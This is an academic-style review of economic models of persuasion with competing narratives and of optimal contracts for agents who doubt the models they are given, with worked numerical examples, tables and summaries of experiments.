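*Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024), a working paper, studies a sender who has to offer her models before anyone knows the result, rather than afterwards, when an explanation for a failure looks like an excuse. She may offer as many as she likes, and the agent adopts the one that best fits what he then sees. The same analysis applies when the agent has information the sender never sees, such as his own past experience.

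By Aina's theorem, the sender can produce a whole list of posteriors, one for each possible result, if and only if the reciprocals of the posteriors' largest movements add up to at least 1.

Each reciprocal is the best fit that a model leading to that posterior can have. A single model's probabilities for all the results add up to 1. Because the agent picks the best-fitting model after each result, the fits of the models he adopts must add up to at least 1. If the best possible fits add up to less, the sender can't induce the listed posteriors. If they add up to 1 or more, she can write one model for each result. She gives each model the best possible fit to its own result and spreads its remaining probability over the other results so that it fits each of them no better than the model written for that result.

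Suppose a project can succeed or fail, and the prior probability that the idea is sound is 0.3. If the sender wants a posterior of 0.7 after a success, the largest movement is 0.7 / 0.3, and its reciprocal is 3/7. The reciprocal for a failure must then be at least 4/7, which allows a posterior of up to 0.3 / (4/7) = 0.525. The agent can therefore become more optimistic after either result. No pilot study could do this, because an agent's posteriors average to his prior when he uses one correct model.

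With a prior of 0.5, no posterior can more than double the probability of either state. Each reciprocal is then at least 1/2, so with two possible results the sender can produce any beliefs she likes. The manager could offer the scientist these two models before he starts:

| | Sound idea succeeds first time | Unsound idea succeeds first time | Fit after a success | Fit after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
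| "Good ideas work at once" | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| "Good ideas need a second run" | 0% | 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

He adopts the top model after a success and the bottom one after a failure. Either way, he ends up thinking there is a 0.8 probability that the idea is sound.

She needs his belief to reach only 4/7 after each result, which the theorem allows whenever his prior is at least 2/7. At that prior, her best pilot study would persuade him half the time, while two well-chosen models would always do so. If the trial had ten possible results instead of two, a prior of 0.06 would be enough. Aina also shows that the sender can produce any beliefs after the real results if she can make the agent expect one more result that never occurs. Each of her models can then assign its spare probability to that imaginary result without affecting those beliefs.

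### The cost of committing early

A sender who waits for the result needs only one model, and it doesn't matter how well that model would fit other results. If the agent has no model of his own, she can then lead him to any belief. Aina defines the loss from committing early as the sender's payoff when she can wait minus her payoff when she must speak first.

In Aina's example, a financial adviser earns a commission on the money investors bet on a rising market. Each investor bets a share of their money equal to the probability they assign to a rise. The adviser doesn't know which investors have had good experiences in the market and which have had bad ones.

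If the investors start at 0.7, the adviser can offer one theory that past performance continues and another that it reverses. Investors with good experiences adopt the first, those with bad experiences adopt the second, and all of them become certain that the market will rise. The adviser is no worse off for committing early.

If investors start at 0.3, the same two theories backfire, because each investor picks the one that predicts a fall and nobody bets on a rise. The adviser's best alternative makes investors with bad experiences certain of a rise but raises the belief of those with good experiences only to 0.43. With 55% of investors in the first group, the adviser earns 74% of the largest possible commission, so committing early costs the other 26%. (Aina gives the cost as 74%, but that is the part the adviser keeps.) The lost 26% is also the most the adviser would pay to learn each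 investor's history.

The sender loses nothing by speaking before the result is known if the agent has a default model. Whether she speaks before or after, her models must fit each possible result better than the default does. The probabilities the default assigns to the results add up to 1, so any models that meet this requirement also satisfy the theorem's condition.

Two conflicting models can also make people's beliefs diverge when they see the same result. In another of Aina's examples, voters hear before an election that the count is 99% accurate. The party of one candidate, Bob, also tells them that the election is rigged. It says that officials will almost certainly declare that Bob lost if he actually wins, and will declare a result at random if he actually loses.

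| Prior probability that Bob is the rightful winner | After officials declare that he won | After officials declare that he lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.996 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

Voters who start above one third become more confident in Bob whatever officials declare, and those who start below it become less confident.

Aina compares this with polls from the 2020 US presidential election. Donald Trump had claimed before the election that postal voting would be rigged. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in confidence that their own vote would be counted accurately was 10.9 percentage points before the election and 51.7 afterwards. Supporters of a losing candidate usually lose some confidence in the count, but the gap was much wider than in earlier elections. The polls are consistent with the theory, but they can't show that people chose the model that best fit the data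 rather than the one they preferred to believe.

### An agent who averages the models

A fully Bayesian agent keeps all the models instead of picking one, updates their weights with Bayes' rule and averages their posteriors using the new weights. Mudekereza's scientist treats the models in his roadmap this way, except that he has doubts about them.

If he gives equal weight to the manager's two stories about first attempts, a success has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the idea is sound, so he learns nothing from the result and his belief stays at 0.5. In general, an average of likelihood functions is a likelihood function, so the manager can no longer make him more optimistic after every result.

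She can still influence him by choosing which models he considers. Suppose the investor gives half his weight to a constant success rate and divides the rest equally among the four possible breaks. He then forecasts a 70% chance of success for the sixth company. This is less than the 80% he would forecast if he adopted the best-fitting model, but well above the 57% he would forecast if nobody had mentioned breaks.

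A list that leaves out the true model can also mislead the scientist on average. Suppose the manager convinces him that sound ideas succeed the first time in 20% of cases and unsound ones never do. A success would make him certain that the idea is sound, while a failure would lower the probability only to 0.44. He expects a success 10% of the time, so he expects his posterior to average 0.5. In fact, first attempts succeed 45% of the time, and his average posterior is 0.69. After enough projects, though not after just one, he would notice that successes were more frequent than he expected.

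Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results go in the same direction if the agent averages models instead of choosing one. Aina shows that the theorem also sets an outer limit for an agent who averages, though the agent usually stays well inside it.

### What people do with competing models

In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) recruited 300 Americans online to test which kind of agent people resemble. Two robots each proposed a way to fill two bags, A and B, with six purple or orange balls each. A computer picked one proposal at random and used it to fill the bags, then picked a bag at random and drew a ball from it. Participants saw the ball and both proposals, but not which proposal the computer had used. They also saw the correct probability of bag A under each proposal, so they only had to combine two numbers.

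In one of the five pairs of proposals, Robot 1 put one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, while Robot 2 put five in A and one in B.

| Ball drawn | Bag A under Robot 1 | Bag A under Robot 2 | Best-fitting robot only | Equal weights | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 25% | 83% | 83% | 54% | 60% |
| Orange | 63% | 17% | 63% | 40% | 43% |

Anyone who follows the best-fitting robot becomes more confident in bag A whichever ball appears.

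Each participant completed seven of these tasks. Of the answers, 33% were within two percentage points of the best-fitting robot's figure. Another 18% matched equal weights, meaning the participant ignored what the ball revealed about the robots. Another 12% matched the worse-fitting robot, and only 8% matched Bayes' rule. More than 40% of participants used the same rule in all seven tasks.

Some participants saw the same pair of proposals twice, with a different ball each time. In half of these cases, both answers were on the same side of 50%, which would never happen with a Bayesian. The average answer was only about five points from the Bayesian one, but few individuals were near that average, so a manager with one scientist can't assume he will respond like the average participant.

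In follow-up experiments, choosing the best-fitting model remained the most common rule when participants didn't know how likely each model was, when they had to make an effort to see the models' predictions, and even when a third model gave the correct Bayesian answer. These experiments involved no persuasion, so they show how people combine models but not how far people trust an interested party.

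*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) added an interested party. An adviser and an investor both saw whether a company had been profitable in each of the last ten years. They knew that it had changed its chief executive once, at an unknown time, and that its chance of a profitable year had been constant under each executive. The adviser sent the investor a date for the change and a success rate for each executive. The investor then estimated the current executive's rate and earned more if the estimate was accurate. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investor didn't know which kind of adviser he had.

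The same record can support very different stories. In one of Barron and Fries's examples, a company has losses in years 1, 4 and 9 and profits in the other seven. If the new executive took over after year 4, the best-fitting estimate of their success rate is 83%. If they took over after year 8, it is 50%. The probabilities of the exact record under these two stories are 0.42% and 0.28%, so neither is clearly implausible. An adviser who wants a low estimate can choose the later date and credit the old executive with the profits in years 5 to 8.

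Advisers adjusted the date and the old executive's success rate to make their claims fit the data, and investors moved further towards claims that fitted better. To test whether fit was the cause, the experimenters varied the fit of a competing story. Investors were less likely to believe a story that fitted worse. Advisers who faced a better-fitting rival story improved the fit of their own and made less biased claims, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory predicts.

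Advisers also influenced investors when both sides knew that the adviser had seen only the public record. A strategic investor would have ignored such an adviser. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the true process that produced the data, they chose the story 49% of the time. Barron and Fries also tried three changes to the setting that might have protected investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

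Choosing the story that fits the data better would have been reasonable if a computer had drawn both stories at random, because the better-fitting one would have been more likely to be true. The investors' mistake was to apply this rule to a story that somebody had written to fit the data.

### Persuading people about causes

Some persuaders supply a causal account without probabilities. In *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2024), a news outlet chooses both the reports its audience will receive and a narrative, which is a list of what affects the outcome. The audience uses the narrative to interpret past data and prefers coverage that makes the future look hopeful. If the narrative is true, the outlet does best to report everything accurately. In the paper's main example, it does even better by combining a false narrative, in which only people's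 own actions matter, with reports that always convey good news correctly but sometimes disguise bad news. The outlet needs both distortions to raise the audience's hopes above the level produced by a true narrative and accurate reports.

*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a sender who can't falsify data but decides which variables the receiver learns about. A naive receiver accepts any causal story that fits the data, so a correlation is enough to persuade him. A sophisticated receiver accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every causal model of the disclosed variables that fits the data.

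Even the sophisticated receiver can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose an MBA has no effect on earnings, but ability and social skills make people more likely both to take the degree and to earn well. Job tenure also raises earnings and is unrelated to having an MBA. An employee knows that MBA graduates earn more, but suspects this is because high earners choose to take the degree. A business school then tells him about tenure.

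In the data, tenure and the degree are uncorrelated overall but correlated among people with the same earnings. If high earnings led people to take the degree, longer tenure would lead more people to take it by raising their earnings, and tenure and the degree would be correlated overall. Of the models of these three variables, only the one in which tenure and the degree each affect earnings is consistent with the data, so the employee wrongly concludes that the degree raises earnings.

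The receiver's sophistication is quite limited, because he considers only models of the variables he has heard about. Unlike a trained economist, he doesn't suspect a hidden common cause. Burkovskaya and Starkov show that one or two well-chosen variables are therefore often enough to convince him of a causal link. Convincing him that there is no link is much harder. If the employer tells the employee about ability, the degree and earnings are still correlated among people of equal ability, so he continues to believe in the link. The employer has to reveal every common cause, and there may be many.

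However, if high earnings actually cause people to take the degree, the sender cannot convince a sophisticated receiver that the degree raises earnings, whichever variables the sender selects.

The order in which senders speak also matters. Suppose a scholarship lottery affects who takes the degree but is unrelated to earnings. If the employer speaks first and mentions the lottery, the employee concludes that high earnings lead people to take the degree. This is also false, but it protects him from the school's argument. Once he knows about both the lottery and tenure, no causal model of the four variables is consistent with the data, so the school has no model to offer him. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, by contrast, the last speaker has the advantage, because a later persuader can always offer a model that fits slightly better, until someone offers one that fits perfectly.

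The two theories suit different amounts of data. Burkovskaya and Starkov assume that the receiver knows, without sampling error, how the disclosed variables are related. That is a reasonable approximation for an employee who has national pay statistics. A scientist with one failed trial is more like the investor who has seen five companies, and is open to whichever explanation best fits his limited data.

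## What pay is worth to an agent who doubts the models

Mudekereza's scientist never trusts a model completely, unlike an investor who adopts the best-fitting story and trusts it fully from then on. He accepts the laboratory's weights on the models, but because his own task is new, he fears that every model on the list is wrong. This fear lowers the value to him of any pay that depends on results and limits what a bonus can achieve.

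Mudekereza adds the fear to a standard contract problem from Grossman and Hart (1983). The principal communicates a roadmap for each action and sets a wage for each outcome. It is easiest to measure wages by the utility they give the agent, so x(y) is the utility of his pay after outcome y.

### How wrong a model might be

If the high model gives a success rate of 80% and the truth is 79%, the scientist has little to fear. He needs a measure of how far the truth might lie from a model, and Mudekereza uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a possible truth p and a model q, it is

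D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. If the true success rate were 0.351, the divergence from the high model would be 0.351 × log(0.351 / 0.8) + 0.649 × log(0.649 / 0.2), or 0.47.

This divergence measures how quickly data would expose the error. It is the average amount that one result adds to the natural logarithm of the odds against the model. At 0.47 per result, ten trials would typically multiply those odds by about 100. If the divergence were much smaller, the error could go unnoticed for a long time.

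### From a model to a valuation

To value his pay under one model, the agent imagines an adversary, whom Mudekereza calls Nature. Nature picks the true distribution p to hurt him, but pays a penalty for moving away from the model q. His pay is then worth

min over p of { average of x under p + D(p‖q) / λ }.

The parameter λ measures how much the agent doubts the model. A larger λ means a smaller penalty, so he worries about possibilities further from the model.

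Nature's best choice is p(y) = q(y) × e^(−λx(y)) / Z, where Z is the average of e^(−λx) under q. This shifts probability towards outcomes that pay the agent less. Since log(p/q) = −λx − log Z, the penalty equals minus the average pay under p, minus (log Z) / λ. Adding the average pay to this penalty gives the agent a value of −(log Z) / λ. Any other distribution r would raise that value by D(r‖p) / λ, so Nature can't do better.

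The agent repeats the calculation for every model in the roadmap, averages the results using the prior μ, and subtracts his effort cost c:

V = −(1/λ) × Σ μ(q) × log( Σ q(y) × e^(−λx(y)) ) − c.

The outer sum runs over the models and the inner one over the outcomes. Lanzani (2025) proposed this formula in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* and called it average robust control. With a single model, it reduces to a criterion that Hansen and Sargent introduced in 2001 for policymakers who distrust their own model of the economy. The adversary is a device for finding out how fragile a plan is, and nobody has to believe it exists.

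With λ = 1 and only the high model, a bonus worth 2 for success and nothing for failure gives an inner sum of 0.8 × e^(−2) + 0.2 = 0.308. The bonus is worth minus the logarithm of that sum, or 1.18, to a scientist who doubts the model. A scientist who trusted the model would value it at 1.60. The doubting scientist acts as if the probability of success were 0.108 / 0.308, or 0.35, instead of 0.8.

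As λ approaches zero, Nature's penalty for departing from a model grows without limit, and the agent's valuation approaches expected utility under the mean model. As λ grows without limit, the penalty vanishes, so the agent counts only the lowest payment in the contract and a bonus is worth nothing to him. The scale of λ depends on the units of utility, so λ = 1 with a bonus of 2 describes the same attitude as λ = 0.1 with a bonus of 20.

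Lanzani derives the formula from assumptions about choices. The main assumption weakens the sure-thing principle, under which a person comparing two bets ignores any event in which both pay the same. The agent obeys the principle when he bets on which model is best or bets on outcomes after learning the best model, but he may break it when he bets on outcomes without knowing which model is best. Lanzani also assumes that the agent would worry equally about whichever model turned out to be best, so a single λ applies to all of them.

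A rational person has reason to doubt in this way. In one of Lanzani's examples, a gambler can stay out or bet on a coin toss, winning or losing 1. He thinks the coin lands heads either 90% or 40% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. The 40% model diverges less from the truth, so he comes to believe it, bets on tails, and loses an average of 0.2 per toss forever. With λ above 0.41, he would have stayed out even if he were certain that 40% was the better model.

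### A cap on every bonus

A larger bonus makes failure more painful by comparison, so Nature gains more by making failure likely. This is how the scientist values different bonuses under the high model with λ = 1:

| Success bonus | Value if he trusts the model | Value if he doubts it | Probability of success he acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.18 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 1.54 | 0.07 |
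| 8 | 6.40 | 1.61 | 0.001 |

The last column also shows how much the agent values each extra unit of bonus when the increase is small. At a bonus of 2, adding 0.1 raises his valuation by about 0.035 instead of 0.08. Mudekereza calls incentives self-defeating for this reason.

A success bonus of any size is worth at most log(1 / 0.2) / λ, because that is the penalty Nature incurs for making failure certain. This cap is 1.61 at λ = 1 and 0.80 at λ = 2. Under the low model, the cap at λ = 1 is only 0.11, because that model's prediction is already close to certain failure.

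Replacing the bonus with a fine for failure doesn't avoid the cap, because a fine of 10 for failure motivates the agent no more than a bonus of 10 for success. Switching from the bonus to the fine subtracts 10 from the pay for both outcomes, which lowers the value of every project by 10. Only the difference between the two payments affects the agent's choice, and that difference stays the same.

The manager also has to make the new project more attractive than the routine one, which pays the same bonus. The scientist doubts the routine project's success rate of 0.5 too, so the value of a bonus on that project is capped at 0.69. Even if he were certain that the high model was the best one, no success bonus could make the new project worth more than 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92 above the routine one. Mudekereza uses the term "incentive capacity" for the largest advantage that any pay scheme can create.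 When it is smaller than the extra effort k that the new project takes, no contract can get the scientist to choose that project.

| Extra effort k | Bonus needed if he trusts the high model | Bonus needed at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | None is enough |

For a scientist without doubt, the incentive capacity is infinite unless the two projects have the same mean success rate, because the manager can multiply any difference by a large enough payment. He can't idle in this model, so she could even pay him for failing. Doubt barely changes the bonus when the effort is small, because it also lowers the value of routine work. As k approaches 0.92, the bonus grows without limit.

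### The cheapest contract

In Mudekereza's problem, the agent is risk-averse, and wages can be as low as the principal likes. If any contract gets him to do what she wants, a cheapest one exists, and it has two familiar properties:

- The agent values the job at exactly what he could get elsewhere. Otherwise she could lower his utility by the same small amount after every outcome, which wouldn't change how he ranks the projects.
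- If she wants anything other than the action that takes least effort, he is indifferent between it and some alternative. Otherwise she could make his pay less risky and save money.

If she wants the action that takes least effort, a fixed wage is cheapest.

More doubt usually makes the contract more expensive. For each action, Mudekereza calculates the average divergence between the roadmap's models and the distributions Nature would choose in their place. More doubt never lowers the wage bill if, under every contract and every level of doubt, this average is at least as large for the action the principal wants as for any other.

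The running example doesn't meet that condition. With small bonuses, Nature distorts the routine project's even odds more than the high model's 80%, so more doubt slightly favours the new project. But the condition is only sufficient. If the extra effort is 0.6 and the scientist is certain that the high model is best, the table shows a bonus of about 2 with or without doubt. But at λ = 1 he values that bonus at about 0.4 less than its average, so the manager has to raise his base pay to keep him in the job.

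The principal sees no need for this extra pay because she trusts the roadmap. Mudekereza argues that she has no reason to doubt it, since she designed it. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but the managers of Circored went wrong by trusting a list of risks they had drawn up themselves.

### Pay in proportion to results

In other research, the principal has the doubts. Carroll showed in 2015 that a principal who doesn't know which actions the agent can take, and who judges each contract by its worst case, should use a linear contract that pays the agent a fixed share of output. In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026), the principal is instead unsure how effort affects outcomes. Mudekereza argues that when the agent has the doubts, the best contracts are typically not linear, and gives an example in which no linear contract works.

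The example has three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, and two actions. The low-effort action gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The high-effort action takes 1 more unit of effort and has two equally weighted models, (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). If the agent's utility increases linearly with the outcome, he prefers low effort whatever the slope.

Even an agent who trusted the models completely would avoid the extra effort, so doubt isn't the reason. All three distributions have a mean of 1, and he would expect the same pay from either action. A wage that is linear in money would fail too, since a risk-averse agent would prefer the low-effort action's steadier outcomes. With any agent, the manager should pay for extreme results here. A bonus for an outcome of either 0 or 2 would have to be at least 1.54 for a trusting agent and 1.92 for one with λ = 1.

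A different example supports Mudekereza's claim better. Suppose the high-effort action has a single model, (0.20, 0.10, 0.70), with a mean of 1.5, and everything else is unchanged. A trusting agent would choose high effort if his utility rose by 2 for each unit of output. For a doubting agent with λ = 1, the best linear contract gives high effort an advantage of only 0.19, well short of the 1 needed to offset the extra effort. When the contract's slope is steep, he focuses mainly on the worst outcome, which high effort makes four times as likely. A bonus of 2.62 paid only for the best outcome would persuade him, because he then loses nothing if the result is 0 instead of 1.

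With only two outcomes, as in the running example, every pay scheme is linear. The manager can't improve the scheme's shape, so the cap matters more.

### Do people dislike wrong models?

Aydogan, Berger and colleagues tested attitudes to misspecification in *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023). They offered 125 students in Milan bets on the colour of a card, which paid €20 or nothing. The students chose the winning colour themselves, so each bet was worth €10 on average. The decks came from piles that differed in what the students knew about them:

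- In one version, half of the decks in the pile were 25% black and half were 75% black.
- In another, all the decks were of these two kinds, in unknown proportions.
- In the last, at least half of the decks were of these two kinds, and the rest might have any composition.

A second set of piles used decks that were entirely red or entirely black. Across both sets, the students would give up 8.4% of the average payoff to know the proportions, and another 5.3% to be sure that the pile held no other kinds of deck. The totals were similar in two further experiments, at 13% for 84 actuaries and 11% for 740 people online.

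The 5.3% supports the idea that people dislike models that may be wrong. The 8.4% is harder to reconcile with average robust control, because an agent who trusts the weights doesn't mind being unsure which model is true. But nobody with a good record had vouched for any weights in this experiment, so a fairer test of Mudekereza's scientist would have a trusted source supply them.

The actuaries' answers also give a reason to question the cap, because they suggest that a fixed λ may exaggerate how quickly doubt reduces the value of a larger bonus. For the decks that were 25% or 75% black, the students gave up €0.37 to rule out other kinds of deck, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.01 per euro if utility is proportional to money. With the same λ, the actuaries, who bet for €200, should have given up about 35% of the average payoff to rule out misspecification, but they gave up only 13% for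 both kinds of uncertainty together. The comparison is rough because the actuaries and students were different people, and only one in ten of the actuaries received real money.

How much the agent trusts the weights on the models matters a great deal to the manager. Aydogan and colleagues set out several rival decision rules, including Abraham Wald's, under which a person considers only the worst model on the list. A more recent rule from Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors adds the fear that the true model is not on the list. The table applies these rules to a success bonus of 2, before effort costs, with the high and low models weighted equally and λ = 1 in the rules that include doubt.

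| Attitude | Value on the new project | Value on the routine project |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the models and the weights | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Doubts the models, trusts the weights | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Trusts the models, ignores the weights | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Doubts the models, ignores the weights | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Only the second agent, Mudekereza's, prefers the new project. He trusts the weights on the models, so uncertainty about which model is true doesn't lower the new project's value to him, and the manager can benefit from spreading the weights across differing models. All of the routine project's uncertainty lies within one model, which he doubts. If he stopped trusting the weights, he would judge the new project by the low model alone, and a success bonus would give him a strong incentive to choose routine work.

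### Doubts about the pay itself

A principal may also create doubt on purpose. In *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023), the agent knows how likely each outcome is but not exactly what he will earn for it. A contract might promise promotion for "research productivity and excellence", for example. The agent judges each action by the least he might earn from it.

Suppose the scientist works for one period and cares only about pay and effort. He can idle (25% success, no effort), do routine work (50%, 1 unit) or try the new project (45%, 2 units). No ordinary contract gets him to try the new project. He will choose it over routine work only if the manager pays at least 20 more for failure than for success, but he will choose it over idling only if she pays at least 10 more for success than for failure.

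A vague contract can do both. The principal tells the agent that she will pay either 24.4 for a success or 20 for a failure, without saying which. He expects 11 from the new project in either case, while routine work could earn him as little as 10 and idling as little as 6.1. After subtracting his effort, the new project and routine work are each worth 9 to him, so he is willing to try the new project.

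The principal loses this advantage if the agent can randomise. If he does routine work with probability 0.8 and idles otherwise, he succeeds 45% of the time and expects the same pay of 11 for only 0.8 units of effort. Dütting and colleagues prove that the principal's gain from ambiguity always disappears when the agent can mix actions.

When he can't, and every outcome has some value to the principal, an ambiguous contract can earn her up to n − 1 times as much as an ordinary one, where n is the number of actions the agent can choose from. She may need n − 1 different pay schemes to get the full benefit, and *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) shows that having one scheme too few can halve her payoff.

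The best ambiguous contracts combine schemes that each pay for a single outcome, although Mudekereza cites this line of work for the view that contracts under ambiguity tend to be linear. Linear contracts, by contrast, protect the agent. If the principal is vague about which of two shares of output the agent will get, one share pays less whatever happens, so the agent assumes he will get that one and the principal gains nothing by being vague.

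### Mistaken agents and mistaken evaluators

An agent who doesn't suspect that her model is wrong may be cheaper to motivate. *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations* (Schumacher and Thysen, 2022) describes a marketer who calls potential customers without their consent. The calls inform people about the product but damage the firm's reputation, and she considers only the first effect.

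Suppose the calls raise the chance of a sale by 20 percentage points through information and lower it by 10 through reputation. The marketer has always made them, so she knows her actual sales. But she expects the chance of a sale to fall by 20 points if she stops, when it would fall by only 10. So a bonus half as large as a well-informed marketer would need is enough to keep her calling.

Schumacher and Thysen find that the principal gains from mistakes in the agent's model without pushing her true payoff below what she could get elsewhere. Under a mild condition on her model, the agent correctly predicts the results of the actions she takes and is wrong only about the alternatives, so her experience may never reveal the mistake. By contrast, Mudekereza's scientist doubts the model even when it is right, and has to be paid for that worry.

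The people who judge the agent can also be mistaken. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025), a school and employers wrongly believe that a student, Alice, has less ability than an identical student, Bob. Alice knows the truth. No contract sets her pay, and she works because employers reward the ability they infer from her results.

When she does better than they expected, they conclude that effort is unusually productive for her and leave their view of her ability unchanged. A school that values effort then assesses her more closely, which makes her results a more reliable signal and gives her a stronger reason to work. If the market rewards only ability, she works harder than Bob but earns less.

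If they overestimate a student's ability instead, they blame disappointing results on unproductive effort and assess the student less. The student then works less, and the results appear to confirm their belief that the student's effort is unproductive. Even a small initial error about ability can lead to a large error about how productive effort is.

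## Choosing the weights on the models

When doubt limits what a bonus can achieve, the manager can still change the roadmap. She can tell the scientist that the new project has a 45% chance of success, or that it has either an 80% or a 10% chance, with equal weight on each. The mean is the same, so a scientist who trusts her models values a success bonus equally either way. A scientist who doubts the models, with λ = 1, values a bonus of 2 at 0.63 under the pair but at only 0.49 under the single model. He values the routine project at 0.57, so if the projects take equal effort, he prefers the new project when she describes it with the pair and the routine project when she uses the single model.

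Mudekereza proves a general version of this. If the principal spreads the prior over more extreme models and keeps the mean model fixed, the wage bill for the project she wants never rises and usually falls.

### Why a wider range lowers the wage bill

Under a model with success rate θ, the doubting agent values a success bonus b at

v(θ) = −(1/λ) × log(1 − θ × (1 − e^(−λb))).

The proof follows from the shape of this function:

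1. The expression inside the logarithm is a straight line in θ.
2. The logarithm of a straight line is concave, and the minus sign makes it convex, so the graph of v against θ curves upwards.
3. The average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at their average. Spreading the prior therefore never lowers the agent's valuation of any contract.
4. His valuation of the routine project stays the same. Any contract that got him to take the job and choose the new project still does.
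5. The principal calculates expected wages from the mean model, which has not changed, so each contract costs her what it did before. She now has at least as many workable contracts at the same prices, and the cheapest of them can't cost more.

The argument also works with more than two outcomes, because the average of e^(−λx) is linear in a model's probabilities.

The principal saves money whenever the spread raises the agent's valuation of her old contract. She can then lower his utility after every outcome by the amount of the rise, and he will still take the job and choose the same project. She saves nothing if the models disagree only about something that doesn't affect his pay, such as whether a failure comes early or late when she pays the same for both.

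Suppose that the new project succeeds 59% of the time on average and takes 0.1 more effort than the routine one. To leave out ordinary risk aversion, let each unit of the scientist's utility cost the manager one unit of money. With λ = 1, her cheapest contracts are:

| | One model: 59% | Two models: 80% (weight 0.7) and 10% (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bonus that gets him to choose the new project | 1.18 | 0.79 |
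| Average bonus she expects to pay | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Value of the bonus to him | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Extra pay needed to cover the difference | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Mudekereza concludes that managers should not hide uncertainty from employees who doubt their models, but the result covers only the project the principal wants. If she described the routine project's 50% as an even mix of 90% and 10%, a bonus of 2 on that project would be worth 0.80 to the scientist instead of 0.57, and he would go back to it. The same theorem therefore gives her a reason to disclose the range for the project she wants but not for the routine one.

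### An agent who distrusts the weights

Mudekereza also considers an agent with the opposite worry. He trusts that one of the models is true but fears that the organisation has given them the wrong weights. Nature, the imaginary adversary, now leaves each model alone and replaces the announced prior μ with a worse one, ν. The agent's valuation, before effort costs, is

min over ν of { average expected pay under ν + D(ν‖μ) / ζ } = −(1/ζ) × log( Σ μ(q) × e^(−ζ × expected pay under q) ).

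Here ζ measures his distrust of the weights, and D is the divergence that also measures distance between outcome models. (The paper's printed formula takes the average under μ. It should be under ν, since otherwise Nature's choice could not affect the agent's pay. The logarithmic formula that follows it is correct.)

A bonus of 2 pays 1.6 on average under the high model and 0.2 under the low one. With ζ = 1, Nature lowers the weight on the high model from 0.5 to 0.20, and the value of the bonus falls from 0.90 to 0.67. If the roadmap contained only the 45% model, Nature would have no weights to move, and the bonus would still be worth 0.90. This agent therefore dislikes a wide range as much as the other agent likes it:

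| Roadmap, all with a mean of 45% | Doubts the models (λ = 1) | Distrusts the weights (ζ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% only | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 60% or 30% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 80% or 10% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The bottom row is hard to accept as a description of a sceptical scientist, because he doubts the models yet is most comfortable with the two that make the most confident predictions. This happens because the same λ applies to every model and Nature incurs a heavy penalty for moving far from a 99% prediction. Many scientists would trust a 99% forecast less than a 45% one, especially for something nobody has tried.

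An employee of a start-up with no track record might distrust both the models and the weights. Mudekereza gives a criterion for this case too, in which Nature distorts the outcomes within each model and then the weights. If Nature may choose any weights, the effect of a wider range depends on which distrust is stronger. The agent's valuation becomes

−(1/ζ) × log( Σ μ(q) × z(q)^(ζ/λ) ),

where z(q) is the average of e^(−λx) under model q. If ζ is larger than λ, the power is a convex function of z, so a spread raises the sum and lowers the valuation. If ζ is smaller than λ, a spread raises the valuation. If they are equal, only the mean matters, and with λ = ζ = 1 every roadmap in the table is worth 0.49.

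A manager needs to know what an employee doubts before showing him a range of scenarios. In the card experiment by Aydogan and colleagues, students had no trusted source for the weights, and they gave up more to learn the weights than to rule out unknown decks. In a new organisation where nobody can vouch for the weights, a wide range of scenarios may well raise the wage bill.

### Real and invented ranges

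The theorem compares two priors with the same mean, regardless of which one the evidence supports. Suppose the laboratory has run many similar projects and knows that each attempt succeeds 45% of the time, whatever the earlier results. The manager could still tell the scientist that the idea is either sound, with an 80% success rate, or unsound, with a 10% rate. If the scientist doubts the models but trusts the weights, the manager's invented range lowers the wage bill just as a real one would.

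To catch her, he has to look at second attempts, because the invented roadmap predicts the correct success rate for first attempts, 45%. After a first success, the roadmap puts the chance of another at 72%, when it is really still 45%.

The false range also misdirects the scientist's learning. A scientist who trusts the roadmap, cares only about successes and works for two periods would explore because he would expect 1.05 successes, as before. He would average 0.93, which is less than the 1.00 he would get from routine work.

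Mudekereza cites Pierre Wack, who helped develop scenario planning at Shell, to support communicating a range. Wack's first condition was that the scenarios rest on a sound analysis of reality. The theorem does not include this condition, so the manager has to impose it herself.

### What it costs to move the weights

A manager who can change the mean as well as the spread has much more influence. Mudekereza lets the principal choose the prior μ and the pay together, starting from a baseline prior μ₀ that the organisation can defend. She minimises

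expected wages under μ + D(μ‖μ₀) / ρ,

subject to the usual conditions that the agent takes the job and chooses the new project. The second term is the credibility cost, and a larger ρ makes it cheaper to move away from the baseline.

The best prior has what statisticians call a logit form:

μ(q) is proportional to μ₀(q) × exp( ρ × [ S(q) − W(q) ] ).

- W(q) is the expected wage if model q is true. Other things equal, she puts less weight on models under which she would pay more.
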